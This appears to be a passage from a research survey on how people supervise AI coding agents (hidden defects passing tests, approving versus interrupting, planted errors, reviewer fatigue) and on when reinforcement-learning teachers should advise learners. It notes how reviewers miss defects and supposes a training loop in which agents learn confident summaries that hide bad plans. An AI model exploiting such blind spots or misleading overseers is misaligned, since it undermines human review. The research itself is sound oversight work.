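*Hedwig* (2026), a proposal for coding agents with adjustable independence, reports a survey of 21 experienced users. Of these developers, 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code.

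Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran an experiment on the shortcut of trusting code because it passes tests. They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks each, in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had an obvious defect in another and a hidden defect in the third. Participants had to get the code through automatic checks before handing it in. The obvious defect made the checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem, while code with the hidden defect passed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

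One participant did nothing on the last hidden-defect task, which left 71 tasks. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. They were usually confident even when they failed, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures for which they gave a rating (79%).

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more than run the compulsory checks, but they often checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not.

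In 23 tasks, participants checked only in general ways, such as asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In 35, they produced a result that exposed the defect, but in five of these they did not understand what the result meant, and in four they recognised the defect but did not fix it.

The six beginner programmers fixed 17% of hidden defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people do not seem to become better reviewers just by delegating more.

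Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. In the second round they checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. One participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. The improvement is encouraging for training reviewers, although practice with the tasks could also explain it. Average confidence on the hidden-defect tasks hardly changed, so participants got better at finding defects but not at knowing when they had missed one.

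The participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, but they could study the code for several minutes, and a third of their tasks contained a hidden defect. People detect a larger share of targets when targets are common, so a programmer whose agent is nearly always right would probably find a smaller share of its defects. The rates also depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed one defect 8% of the time and another 75% of the time.

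### Why gaze and heart signals did not reveal lapses

If a sensor could detect that a reviewer had stopped checking properly, a program could prompt her to take a break or look again. Dissanayake and colleagues had participants wear smart glasses that recorded where they looked and a watch that recorded heart and breathing signals.

The link between how often participants' eyes rested on one spot, called a fixation, and whether they fixed a hidden defect was too uncertain to be useful once the analysis accounted for time spent and task order. Overall, participants made about 147 fixations per minute when they fixed the defect and 167 when they missed it. But among the 16 who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, the rate was about seven per minute higher in the successful task. The overall comparison had mixed differences between people with changes in the same person, and those who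 found more defects may simply have had a steadier gaze to begin with.

The heart and breathing measures from the watch did not reliably separate successes from failures either, and the pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use. Physical arousal fell gradually over the session, probably because people were getting used to the laboratory. More fundamentally, someone may have the same heart rate whether they are concentrating hard on the right test or the wrong one. The researchers also averaged the signals over whole tasks, which could have hidden short lapses.

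Simpler measures did better. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They were not typing for 62% of the time in the successful tasks and 43% in the rest, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. However, some of the extra minutes must have gone into repairing the defect after finding it, so a supervisor who spends longer on a task has not necessarily checked it better.

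Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. Of the 16 people who succeeded at one task and failed at the other, 10 rated themselves more thorough in the successful task and only one less thorough. The ratings were useful only for comparing the same person across tasks, because some people call themselves thorough whatever they do.

### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

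Mackworth's observers did better after an interruption, and an obvious failure might similarly make a reviewer more attentive. In one of the interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues used to prepare their experiment, a user recalled that an AI system had once cited an article that did not exist, and that this had "snapped me out of it".

In the experiment, participants found hidden defects about equally often before (39%) and after (40%) the obvious one. A difference appeared only when the researchers looked at what came between the obvious defect and the hidden one. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after the obvious one, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success might therefore be enough to restore a person's trust in the agent.

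The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from six, so two or three unusually careless participants could account for most of the difference. In the smaller group, the task with the hidden defect also always came last in its round, when people may have been more tired. The counts don't match either, because 40% of 35 tasks is 14 but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing success belonged to the smaller group, its rate would double. The difference was statistically significant, even after adjusting for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive rather than conclusive. It justifies a larger experiment but is too weak to base a product design on.

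### Approving less and interrupting more

People can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users move toward this approach as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of *turns* (the stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

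Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise, but differently. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch and step in. This is plausible, and the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without examining its work.

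Other explanations fit the same figures. New users start with the prompts on by default, and a user who has switched them off can no longer reject a command, so she has to interrupt instead. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The study covered only people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged several a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the beginning.

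The largest gap in the evidence is that interruptions show only the problems people noticed. To know whether experienced users supervise well, we would also need to know how many problems they missed, which the experiment with planted commands measured. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent had improved, because they were watching it less closely, or both.

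A person who only watches an agent, ready to interrupt, may also be too late to stop the most serious mistakes, because a command that deletes a database can finish before anyone reacts. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the very longest run for more than 45 minutes. Someone who watches one of those for a rare mistake may start to miss things, as people did in Mackworth's clock experiment, and someone who does other work meanwhile depends on being called in time.

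Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anything safer. The company would benefit if there were no such rule, but its later experiment supports the argument by showing that a person who must approve every action can still stop very few dangerous ones. No one has run the same test on people who watch an agent and interrupt it, so we don't know whether that is safer. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 users preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, which would replace many small questions with a few larger ones.

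### Can better working conditions help the reviewer?

Mitchell and colleagues object in a position paper that companies expect users to catch an agent's mistakes but give them few ways to do so. Users have to pursue their own goals, follow a fast stream of plans and commands, and judge each request like an expert. The paper argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that this work harms users' own abilities.

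It adds that the damage could spread to the agent through training, because developers often train language models on people's reactions. If a tired user approves a plan because the summary sounds confident, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries over correct plans. Later users will then find bad plans harder to spot and approve more of them. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have no experiment showing it.

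Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise an action whose consequences she must foresee. People have changed their habits, shifting from approving actions to interrupting agents, but nobody has yet shown that the new habits catch more mistakes.

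Of the remedies in the paper, planted errors are the closest to what experiments have tried. An organisation inserts known mistakes into the agent's work and checks whether the reviewer finds them. If she misses several, she gets a break, a different task or more training. Airport security has long used this method, with software that adds images of forbidden objects to X-rays of passengers' bags. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on how well this measures a screener's performance. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can also measure how carefully people read an agent's commands. Neither the research nor the experiment shows that planted errors help people find real mistakes in an agent's work.

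There is some reason to think planted errors would help people catch real ones, because they make targets more common. If the ideal observer from the earlier calculation, who has a sensitivity of 2 and treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, reviews 1,000 commands of which ten are dangerous, she catches about one. If her employer adds 100 planted commands, a tenth of what she sees is dangerous, and she catches four or five of the ten real ones. But she also rejects about 18 harmless commands instead of hardly any and has 100 more prompts to read, which takes up some of the attention that planting errors is meant to improve.

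Rotation can mean moving people between tasks, or having them do the same task sometimes with the agent and sometimes without it. The second kind also lets them practise skills they would otherwise lose. The paper bases its case for rotation on research into other kinds of automation, including a 1996 study of how handing tasks back and forth affects people's monitoring. It cites vigilance experiments to support breaks, and duty limits for airline crews to support splitting long jobs into shifts. This evidence makes the remedies reasonable to try, but it does not show how long someone can usefully review an agent's code.

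Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that people write down their own decision before they see the AI's. In a 2021 study of people making decisions with an AI's advice, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that making people think first in such ways can reduce their reliance on wrong advice, although users may like these systems less. A programmer cannot write down her own answer to every command an agent proposes, so the method suits a few important decisions better than a stream of prompts.

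An employer could also watch for warning signs, such as a reviewer who approves as much as before in less and less time. Dissanayake and colleagues found longer working times in successful tasks, which gives this idea some support. But a reviewer who knows she is being timed can wait a minute before clicking, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the records to judge her performance. They also suggest checking whether a reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes rise, which they mark as one of their new proposals.

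Finally, the paper recommends that whoever reviews an agent's work should not benefit from approving it. With a coding agent, the reviewer is usually the user, who wants to finish her task and has to click "yes" to continue. A separate reviewer would have less reason to hurry but would know less about what the user wanted, and that knowledge was the user's only advantage over the classifier.

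## Who judges better when help is needed, the teacher or the learner?

In *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, Clouse (1996) let the learner decide when it needed help. The learner asked for advice in states where the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values was small, because a small gap meant it had no clear preference among its actions and so little confidence. Torrey and Taylor (2013) computed the gap from the teacher's Q-values instead and had the teacher give advice where the gap was large.

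They needed such a rule because their teacher had an advice budget. They gave three reasons for the limit: human students have limited patience, some settings restrict communication between agents, and too much advice can hold back a learner that differs a lot from its teacher. Watching the learner did not count against the budget.

### How much does a state matter?

The *importance* of a state is the gap between the highest and the lowest Q-value in it:

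$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Most experiments on this question use Pac-Man, a game in which the player moves through a maze and eats dots for points until a ghost catches it. A few larger dots, called power pellets, make the ghosts edible for a short time, and eating a ghost earns far more points than eating a dot.

Suppose Pac-Man stands at a junction with a ghost on the left and a power pellet on the right. A trained teacher's Q-values might be 1,500 for left, 1,760 for up and 1,850 for right (invented figures). The importance of the state is 1,850 − 1,500 = 350. In a quiet corridor, the values might be 1,800 for left and 1,790 for right, which gives an importance of 10. With a threshold of 200, the teacher would give advice at the junction but not in the corridor.

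The measure is pessimistic because it compares the best action with the worst one, even if the learner would never choose the worst. It also leaves out the values of the actions in between. If one state has four actions worth 0, 100, 100 and 100, and another has four worth 0, 0, 0 and 100, both have an importance of 100. But a learner that picks at random loses an average of 25 points in the first state and 75 in the second, so advice is worth three times as much in the second.

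In *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014) tried two measures that use all the Q-values in a state: their variance and their average distance from the mean. In Pac-Man, neither did significantly better than the simple gap. This may be partly because they have the same weakness as the gap. Both give the two states in the example the same score.

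### Four rules for the teacher

Torrey and Taylor compared four ways for a teacher to spend its budget. They differ mainly in how much the teacher has to know.

In *early advising*, the teacher gives advice in every state until the budget runs out, on the assumption that a beginner needs help most. The teacher only has to know the right action, but much of the advice goes to states where any action would do.

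In *importance advising*, the teacher gives advice only where the importance reaches a threshold. This requires accurate Q-values and a well-chosen threshold. If the threshold is too low, the rule turns into early advising, and if it is too high, the teacher rarely gives advice. Even with a good threshold, the teacher wastes advice on a learner that would have acted correctly anyway.

*Mistake correcting* avoids this waste. The learner announces its next action, and the teacher steps in only if the state is important and the action is wrong. This requires the learner to send an extra message at every step.

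In *predictive advising*, the teacher watches the learner and trains a model to predict its next action, instead of relying on announcements. The teacher steps in when the model predicts a mistake in an important state. A wrong prediction can waste advice or cause the teacher to miss a mistake. Prediction is hard because the learner keeps changing and sometimes acts at random. In Pac-Man, the predictions were right about 80% of the time in most pairings of teacher and learner, but only 61% of the time when the learner had a much cruder description of the game than the teacher.

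A human teacher has no table of Q-values and has to judge importance intuitively. She may also find it hard to predict the learner's next action. Amir and colleagues left predictive advising out of their comparison because they did not want to assume that a person would build a model of the learner's behaviour.

### Results with a limited budget

Torrey and Taylor ran each of their Pac-Man experiments at least 30 times. The learner played 1,000 games each time, and the teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice in total, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Learners with a crude description of the game eventually averaged about 2,600 points, while those with a more informative description reached about 3,800.

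Every rule helped the weaker learner, even early advising. For the stronger learner, the effect of 1,000 pieces of advice depended on when the teacher gave them. Early advising made no significant difference, importance advising helped a little, predictive advising helped more and mistake correcting helped most.

The better rules also required the teacher to watch for longer, because a more selective teacher skips more states. With the best settings for the stronger learner, the teacher spread its advice over 20 games with importance advising, 60 with predictive advising and 100 with mistake correcting.

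Some of the advantage may come from tuning. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the one that worked best, while early advising has no threshold to tune. Someone who trains a single robot cannot repeat the training ten times to find the best threshold.

Timing mattered less in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. No single move wins or loses the task, and mistake correcting and importance advising had only small advantages. Predictions were right about half the time, and predictive advising was often no better than early advising.

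A teacher can help without being better than its learner. In Pac-Man, teachers with the crude description helped learners with the informative one, as long as the teachers corrected or predicted mistakes, and the learners later overtook them. But a bad enough teacher can do lasting damage. Taylor and colleagues tested a half-trained teacher in a small battle from the strategy game StarCraft, where a soldier should shoot an enemy from behind a barrier. The soldier loses a little reward at every step, so dying quickly is better than wandering about. Learners with the poor teacher settled on getting killed, which made it much harder for them to learn to win.

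### Three rules for the learner

Amir and colleagues took Torrey and Taylor's rules for the teacher and added three for the learner. Under all three, the teacher looks only when the learner asks.

Under *Ask Important*, the learner applies the importance formula to its own Q-values and asks for help when the gap is large. Under *Ask Uncertain*, which is Clouse's rule, it asks when the same gap is small. The invented cases below show how the two rules work with the thresholds that Amir and colleagues used (above 50 for Ask Important, below 30 for Ask Uncertain).

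| Situation | Learner's Q-values | Learner's gap | Ask Important | Ask Uncertain | Teacher's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction with ghost, early in training | left 620, up 610, right 605 | 15 | silent | asks | 350 |
| Junction with ghost, later | left 640, up 760, right 780 | 140 | asks | silent | 350 |
| Quiet corridor | left 700, right 690 | 10 | silent | asks | 10 |
| Quiet corridor, after an unlucky game | left 700, right 610 | 90 | asks | silent | 10 |

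At the junction early in training, the learner is about to walk into the ghost. Ask Important misses this because the learner has not yet learned that the choice matters. Later, the learner asks for help there when it would already choose correctly on its own. In the corridor after an unlucky game, it asks unnecessarily because its Q-values are still noisy and one bad experience has made a harmless move look dangerous.

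Ask Uncertain catches the early mistake at the junction, but it also has the learner ask for help in the quiet corridor, where the values are close because both directions are about equally good. A small gap between the values can mean either that the learner doesn't know which action is better or that neither is, and the rule doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

*Ask Unfamiliar* ignores Q-values. It comes from work by Chernova and Veloso (2007), whose learner imitated demonstrations and received no rewards. In the version that Amir and colleagues tested, the learner describes each state as a list of numbers, such as the distance to the nearest ghost, and finds the most similar state it has already visited. It asks if the distance between the two lists is above a threshold:

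$$\text{distance}(s, \text{NN}(s)) > t,$$

where $\text{NN}(s)$ is the nearest neighbour of state $s$. The learner needs a memory of past states and a sensible way of comparing them. Plain distance treats all differences alike, so an unusual pattern of dots can seem as new as an unusual pattern of ghosts. An unfamiliar state may also be unimportant, and a familiar one can still be a place where the learner always goes wrong.

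### How did they compare in Pac-Man?

Amir and colleagues let a learner play 100 games by itself, then gave it a simulated teacher that could give only a limited amount of advice. Under every rule, the teacher could see the learner's intended action before advising. After every 100 games, they paused training and had the learner play 30 test games without help. They ran the experiment 30 times and averaged the results.

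Correct Important, the rule that combines mistake correcting with an importance threshold, worked best. After 200 games with the teacher, the learner averaged 3,056 points under this rule, compared with 2,688 under the next best. All the rules did better than no advice.

But the teacher had to watch 72,382 states on average, compared with 6,359 under Ask Unfamiliar, the learner's most demanding rule. At one second per state, a person would need 20 hours instead of an hour and three quarters. The extra 18 hours would improve the score by about 14%.

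The learner's three rules did not differ significantly from one another or from Early Correcting, in which the teacher corrects every mistake until the budget runs out. Like a teacher using Correct Important, a teacher using Early Correcting watches every state and knows the right action, but it did no better than a learner that decided for itself when to ask. Correct Important's advantage therefore came from knowing which mistakes were worth correcting.

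### Why does the teacher know which mistakes matter?

The teacher has been caught by ghosts many times and has learned what a power pellet leads to, and its Q-values at the junction reflect this experience. A learner that has seldom eaten a ghost has little reason to value the pellet, and one that has seldom met a ghost at a junction sees little difference between going left and going right. The learner can detect a large difference in value between actions only after learning it from experience, and by then it needs less help.

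Importance is a good guide to when help is needed in Pac-Man because a wrong move can end the game. Amir and colleagues expect it to work poorly in tasks where an agent can undo most of its mistakes, such as when a robot mapping new territory can turn around. They think rules based on uncertainty or unfamiliarity would be more useful there. The teacher's advantage would then shrink, because a learner needs no expert knowledge to tell where it has been.

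The teacher's Q-values are also flawed because they estimate the total reward if the teacher goes on playing, whereas the learner follows one piece of advice and then returns to its own policy. A skilled player may run past a ghost to reach a pellet because it knows how to escape afterwards, but the same move can be fatal for a beginner.

In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) trained six Pac-Man players that gave different weight to future rewards. Each player then served as a teacher, giving advice at every fourth step, up to 1,000 times. The best player, which averaged 3,634 points, was not the best teacher, and the weakest, which averaged 2,493, was one of the two most helpful.

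Those two teachers' scores varied least from game to game relative to their average. Perhaps steady players choose moves that turn out well whatever happens next. In a further test with 30 teachers trained in the same way, steadier players again tended to be better teachers, but the correlation was only about 0.3. Steadiness might also help in choosing human teachers, but all the teachers and learners in these experiments were programs.

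### Can a teacher learn when to speak?

In 2014, Zimmer, Viappiani and Weng proposed letting the teacher use reinforcement learning to find a rule for when to advise, instead of giving it one. Their teacher has two actions, to advise or to stay silent, and its state includes the learner's state, the learner's intended action, the remaining budget and how long the learner has been training. Its reward depends on how well the learner does.

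In *Q-Teaching*, the method that Fachantidis and colleagues developed, the teacher receives a reward as soon as it gives advice:

$$r_T = Q(s, a^*) - Q(s, \hat{a}).$$

Here $a^*$ is the action the teacher recommends and $\hat{a}$ is the action the learner would otherwise take. If the learner does not announce its action, the teacher assumes the worst one, and the reward is then exactly the importance of the state. The teacher receives no reward when it gives no advice. By teaching one new learner after another, it learns when to give advice and when to save it for a state where it would help more. A fixed threshold cannot do this, and may use up the budget on states that only just qualify.

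The best method differed between the two kinds of Pac-Man learner. For the weaker one, Zimmer's method gave the highest average score over 1,000 games (2,145), followed by Q-Teaching (2,103) and mistake correcting (2,086), compared with 1,485 without advice. For the stronger one, mistake correcting with a tuned threshold did best, raising the average by 350 points to 3,430, while the best version of Q-Teaching raised it by 155.

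The ranking looks different if the time the teacher spends watching matters. With the stronger learner, mistake correcting used up its budget in 240 games and Q-Teaching in 13, so Q-Teaching gave a little under half the benefit with about a twentieth of the games watched. Fachantidis and colleagues did not design Q-Teaching to save the teacher's attention and did not count the states the teacher watched, but a human teacher would notice the difference.

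The main difficulty is training the teacher. Q-Teaching needed 14,000 games in this case, from 500 sessions that each had a new learner and lasted 28 games on average. Zimmer's method has to follow each learner to the end of its 1,000 games, so it needed 500,000. No person could practise teaching for that many games. A program might learn a teaching policy in simulation and then tell a person when to look, but it would have learned the timing from simulated learners and a teacher that never tires.

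### Learners that use neural networks

In larger tasks, a neural network usually computes the Q-values, an approach called deep reinforcement learning. Networks make new measures of uncertainty possible. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) compared several ways for such a learner to decide when to ask for advice.

To measure *uncertainty*, they used a network with built-in random noise. Training adjusts the noise, which affects the network's output less as the network becomes surer of its answers. The learner calculates how much the noise makes the Q-value of its preferred action vary, and is more likely to ask for help when the variation is larger.

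The learner measures *novelty* with two extra networks. The first has random settings that never change, so it always turns a given state into the same arbitrary list of numbers. The second is trained to predict that list for the states the learner studies. Its predictions are good for states like those it was trained on and bad for new ones, so a larger error means a newer state. This works like Ask Unfamiliar, but the learner does not have to search through everything it has seen.

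Both measures fall as the learner gains experience, whether or not it has ever had help. A learner that has taught itself a bad policy is therefore certain and familiar with its surroundings, so it stops asking. Ilhan and colleagues instead train the predicting network only on states in which the teacher has given advice. The network's error, which they call *advice novelty*, then stays high in states unlike those the learner has had advice about, even if the learner has visited them often.

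They tested the idea in a small maze with pits, where the learner earned a reward only by reaching the goal within 50 steps. In one version, the teacher was absent for the first 25,000 of 100,000 steps, and by the time it arrived the learner had settled on a poor policy. The learner ignored the teacher and failed to improve under the uncertainty and novelty rules, but it asked for advice and learned when it used advice novelty. This is a practical advantage because human teachers often arrive late or leave for a while.

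Ilhan and colleagues also used simplified versions of five Atari games, in which the learner took 1.5 million steps. The percentages below are how much higher each rule's final score was than that of early advising, averaged over the games.

| When the learner asks | Budget of 50,000 | Budget of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +5.6% | +15.9% |
| When uncertain | +9.7% | +12.1% |
| When the state is new | +17.0% | +10.8% |
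| When advice about the state is new | +20.3% | +17.1% |

With the smaller budget, choosing carefully when to ask was clearly better than asking at random. With the larger budget, asking at random was almost as good as the best rule and better than two of the others. The other rules had been tuned for the smaller budget, separately for each game, so the larger budget tested how well those settings carried over. In the maze, asking at random failed completely with a small budget, because the learner had to follow the teacher for many steps in a row to reach the goal, and scattered advice never got it that far.

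More advice sometimes led to worse performance. When Ilhan and colleagues raised the advice budget in the maze from 5,000 to 50,000, the performance of early advising collapsed because the learner followed advice for so long that it gained too little experience with its own policy. None of the rules accounts for how much advice is left, so a learner has no basis for deciding whether to use it sparingly.

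These budgets are very large for a person, who would need almost 28 hours to give 50,000 pieces of advice at two seconds each. One way to reduce that time is to reuse advice. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner asks for advice when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold that adapts during training. It also trains a model of the teacher and uses it once the budget runs out. The method decides when to reuse advice based on the teacher model's own uncertainty. A teacher model that is confident but wrong would still mislead the learner, and no one would be supervising to notice the error.

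### Paying to see a reward

A learner can also ask for a score instead of an action. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent receives a reward automatically after every step. But if only a person can tell whether the agent did well, each reward takes some of her attention, and the agent has to decide which ones are worth asking for. The rewards it does not see still count towards its goal, but it cannot learn from them.

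Suppose the delivery robot can leave parcels at people's desks or in the mailroom, and only the recipients know which they prefer. The robot believes desks are better but estimates a 30% chance that the mailroom is better by 2 points per parcel. If one rating would show which is better and 50 deliveries remain, the rating is worth 0.3 × 2 × 50 = 30 points. With five deliveries left, it is worth only 3. If the robot loses 5 points by asking, it should ask at the start but not near the end (the figures are invented).

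A score comes after the action, so it cannot prevent the mistake it reveals, and it doesn't identify the better action. But the person doesn't have to be present when the agent chooses, as she does when giving advice. She can rate ten deliveries after lunch. When single mistakes do little harm, this may suit her much better than watching the agent or waiting for it to ask for help.

### A teacher who steps in too soon

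In Torrey and Taylor's experiments, the budget forced the teacher to be selective. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied teachers with no such budget, though they could interrupt only once per problem. A small language model acted as the student and wrote out its reasoning on 1,500 problems in mathematics, debugging and brain teasers. Four larger models, including GPT-5.2, each acted as the teacher. The teacher saw the reasoning 50 characters at a time and chose after each piece whether to wait or interrupt with a message.

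The teachers interrupted on 90% of problems, on average after only 18% of the reasoning. Two of the teachers usually stepped in before they had seen 100 characters, barely a sentence. Without help the student solved 43% of the problems, so it needed help with at most 57%, and more than a third of the interruptions came on problems it would have solved by itself.

Interrupting was still useful on balance. It corrected a wrong answer in 25.5% of cases and made a right answer wrong in 5.4%. But the student did no better on related problems afterwards, even when it could see the whole exchange. The messages often gave away most of the solution, so they probably contained little that applied to a new problem.

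The teachers did much better when they could read the full reasoning first and knew whether the final answer was right. They then interrupted on 54% of problems, but on fewer than 3% of the problems the student would have solved. Without that information, a teacher that sees a doubtful first step cannot know whether the student is about to correct it. The same gap in knowledge separates importance advising from mistake correcting, because a teacher may understand the task perfectly and still not know what the learner will do next.

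Teo and colleagues also had 50 people act as the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers. Those who read the reasoning piece by piece stepped in on 74% of problems, after seeing about three quarters of the text. The models stepped in on 94%, after about a quarter of the text. On problems that the student would have solved without help, people stepped in 37% of the time and the models 72%. People also gave away less of the answer.

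So people were better at leaving a learner alone, at least in sessions of six short puzzles with nothing else to do. But someone who reads three quarters of every attempt before deciding uses far more attention than someone who interrupts at once. Waiting is also more workable with a written attempt, where the student can go back and correct a wrong step, than at a junction with a ghost, where a teacher who waits to see whether the learner corrects itself may be too late.

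The student in this study was a program, so the results are weak evidence about how people learn from such help. The teacher also faced no penalty for interrupting. But when Teo and colleagues told the models to intervene only if truly necessary, the results were much the same. A teacher that calls every state important has the same fault as a learner that asks about every state. In both cases someone else has to filter out the moments that don't matter, which is the reason for dividing the decision between teacher and learner.

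## How can the teacher and the learner choose the moments together?

Amir and colleagues split the decision of when to advise between the learner, which is present in every state, and the teacher, who knows better which states matter. The learner decides when the teacher should look, and the teacher then decides whether to give advice.

### From request to advice

The method repeats the same few steps:

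1. The learner enters a state and applies its own rule for asking. If the rule gives no reason to ask, the learner acts alone and the teacher never sees the state.
2. Otherwise the learner requests attention and shows the teacher the state and the action it intends to take.
3. The teacher assesses the state. If the teacher declines to advise, the learner carries out its intended action. The refusal takes some attention but uses none of the advice budget.
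4. If the teacher advises, the learner takes the advised action and learns from the result as usual. The teacher keeps watching the states that follow and gives more advice where necessary.
5. Once the learner is choosing correctly again, the teacher stops watching until the next request.

Any rule for the learner can be paired with any rule for the teacher. In the main pairing, Ask Important with Correct Important, the learner asks when the gap in its Q-values is above 50. The teacher advises when the gap in its own Q-values is above 200 and the learner's intended action is wrong.

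Three invented cases from Pac-Man show what can happen:

| Situation | Learner's Q-values | Learner's gap | Teacher's gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, ghost on the left | left 700, up 620, right 610 | 90 | 350 | Learner asks, teacher advises "right" |
| Quiet corridor | left 700, right 610 | 90 | 10 | Learner asks, teacher declines |
| Another junction, ghost on the left | left 650, up 640, right 630 | 20 | 350 | Learner doesn't ask and meets the ghost |

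At the first junction, the learner prefers left because it has often found dots there. Left is not the best action, but the learner correctly judges that the choice matters, so it asks for the teacher's attention. In the corridor, it asks when it doesn't need help. At the other junction, the learner's values for the actions are nearly equal, so it doesn't ask. It goes left, which the teacher would have prevented if they had been watching.

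The fourth step matters when one mistake leads to another. Suppose the learner turns right as advised, then plans to turn back towards the dots. The teacher is still watching and can correct this, even if the learner's gap in the new state is only 30 and it would not have asked. Amir and colleagues expected this step to help because a teacher who is already paying attention can judge the next few states better than the learner can. But adding it to the rules under which the learner alone decides made no significant difference.

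### A filter in two stages

Suppose a learner passes through 1,000 states, of which 100 are important, and requests attention in 500 (invented figures).

| | Important | Unimportant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner asks | 90 | 410 | 500 |
| Learner acts alone | 10 | 490 | 500 |

*Recall* is the share of important states in which the learner asks, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of requests that concern important states, here 90 out of 500, or 18%. When recall is low, the teacher misses chances to help, and when precision is low, the teacher wastes time looking at unimportant states.

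The teacher can make up for low precision by declining the 410 requests made in unimportant states, which saves the whole advice budget for important ones. The teacher still has to look 410 times without giving advice. But even a more skilled teacher can't help in the ten important states where the learner never asked, unless one of them comes right after a piece of advice.

The learner should therefore ask too often rather than too rarely, at least when a look takes little effort and a missed state can end the game. But there is a limit to how many extra requests are worthwhile. If a lower threshold made the learner ask in 800 states and catch 98 of the 100 important ones, the teacher would have to assess 300 more states to find eight more important ones. That is about 38 looks for each additional important state, compared with fewer than six for each one found in the original 500 requests.

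The filter might help a human teacher in a way that it cannot help a simulated one, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, and the learner's requests make important states more common among those the teacher sees. Suppose the teacher is the ideal observer from the vigilance calculations, with a sensitivity of 2 and no preference between misses and false alarms. If she watches all 1,000 states, of which 10% are important, she recognises about 46 of the 100. If she watches only the 500 that the learner selects, of which 18% are important, she recognises about 60% of the 90, or 54. She therefore finds more important states while watching half as many states, although she never sees ten of the important ones. This assumes that she can judge the selected states as easily as the others, which may be false if the learner's false alarms closely resemble real dangers.

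### What the joint method saved in Pac-Man

Amir and colleagues compared the joint method with Correct Important alone, which requires the teacher to watch constantly. Learners scored around 3,000 points with either method. The joint method's average was 18.5 points higher, a statistically significant but tiny difference.

The teacher assessed 64,711 states under the joint method, about 11% fewer than the 72,382 under constant watching. This reduction is surprisingly small, given that the learner requested attention in only about half of the states it visited.

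The length of the teaching period explains this. Under the joint method, the budget lasted for 140 games. For constant watching, the paper gives 90 games in one place and 50 in another, but it later mentions a gap of 50 games between the two methods, which fits 90. On that figure, the constantly watching teacher assessed about 804 states per game and the joint teacher about 462, or 43% fewer. But the joint teacher found fewer occasions for advice in each game, so using up the same budget took 56% more games, which erased most of the saving in states assessed.

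The joint method therefore offers a modest gain to the driver in the car and none to the expert in the laboratory.

The learner's requests in Pac-Man picked out the right moments only a little better than no selection at all. Both teachers used up their budgets, so the joint teacher needed only 11% fewer looks for each piece of advice. In the invented example, raising the share of important states from 10% to 18% would cut the number of looks by 44%.

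Part of the reason, as Amir and colleagues note, is that the learner's Q-values were inaccurate and caused many false alarms. Two other reasons are likely. Correct Important requires a mistake as well as an important state, and a learner that has already discovered a large gap in value between its actions often knows which one to take. The learner also improved over the longer teaching period, which left fewer mistakes to correct. Amir and colleagues credit the method's success to the learner's high recall for important states, but such a learner could still miss many important mistakes.

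They also tested whether the learner's choice of states mattered. In a control condition, the learner requested attention at random in half of its states, about the same rate as Ask Important. It learned less than with Ask Important, and its teacher assessed more states over a longer period. The learner's estimates of importance therefore helped, although random choice is a weak baseline.

### Why the other two kinds of request did badly

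Amir and colleagues also paired Correct Important with the learner's two other rules, Ask Uncertain and Ask Unfamiliar. Both pairings helped the learner somewhat compared with no advice, but they did significantly worse than random requests and took more of the teacher's attention.

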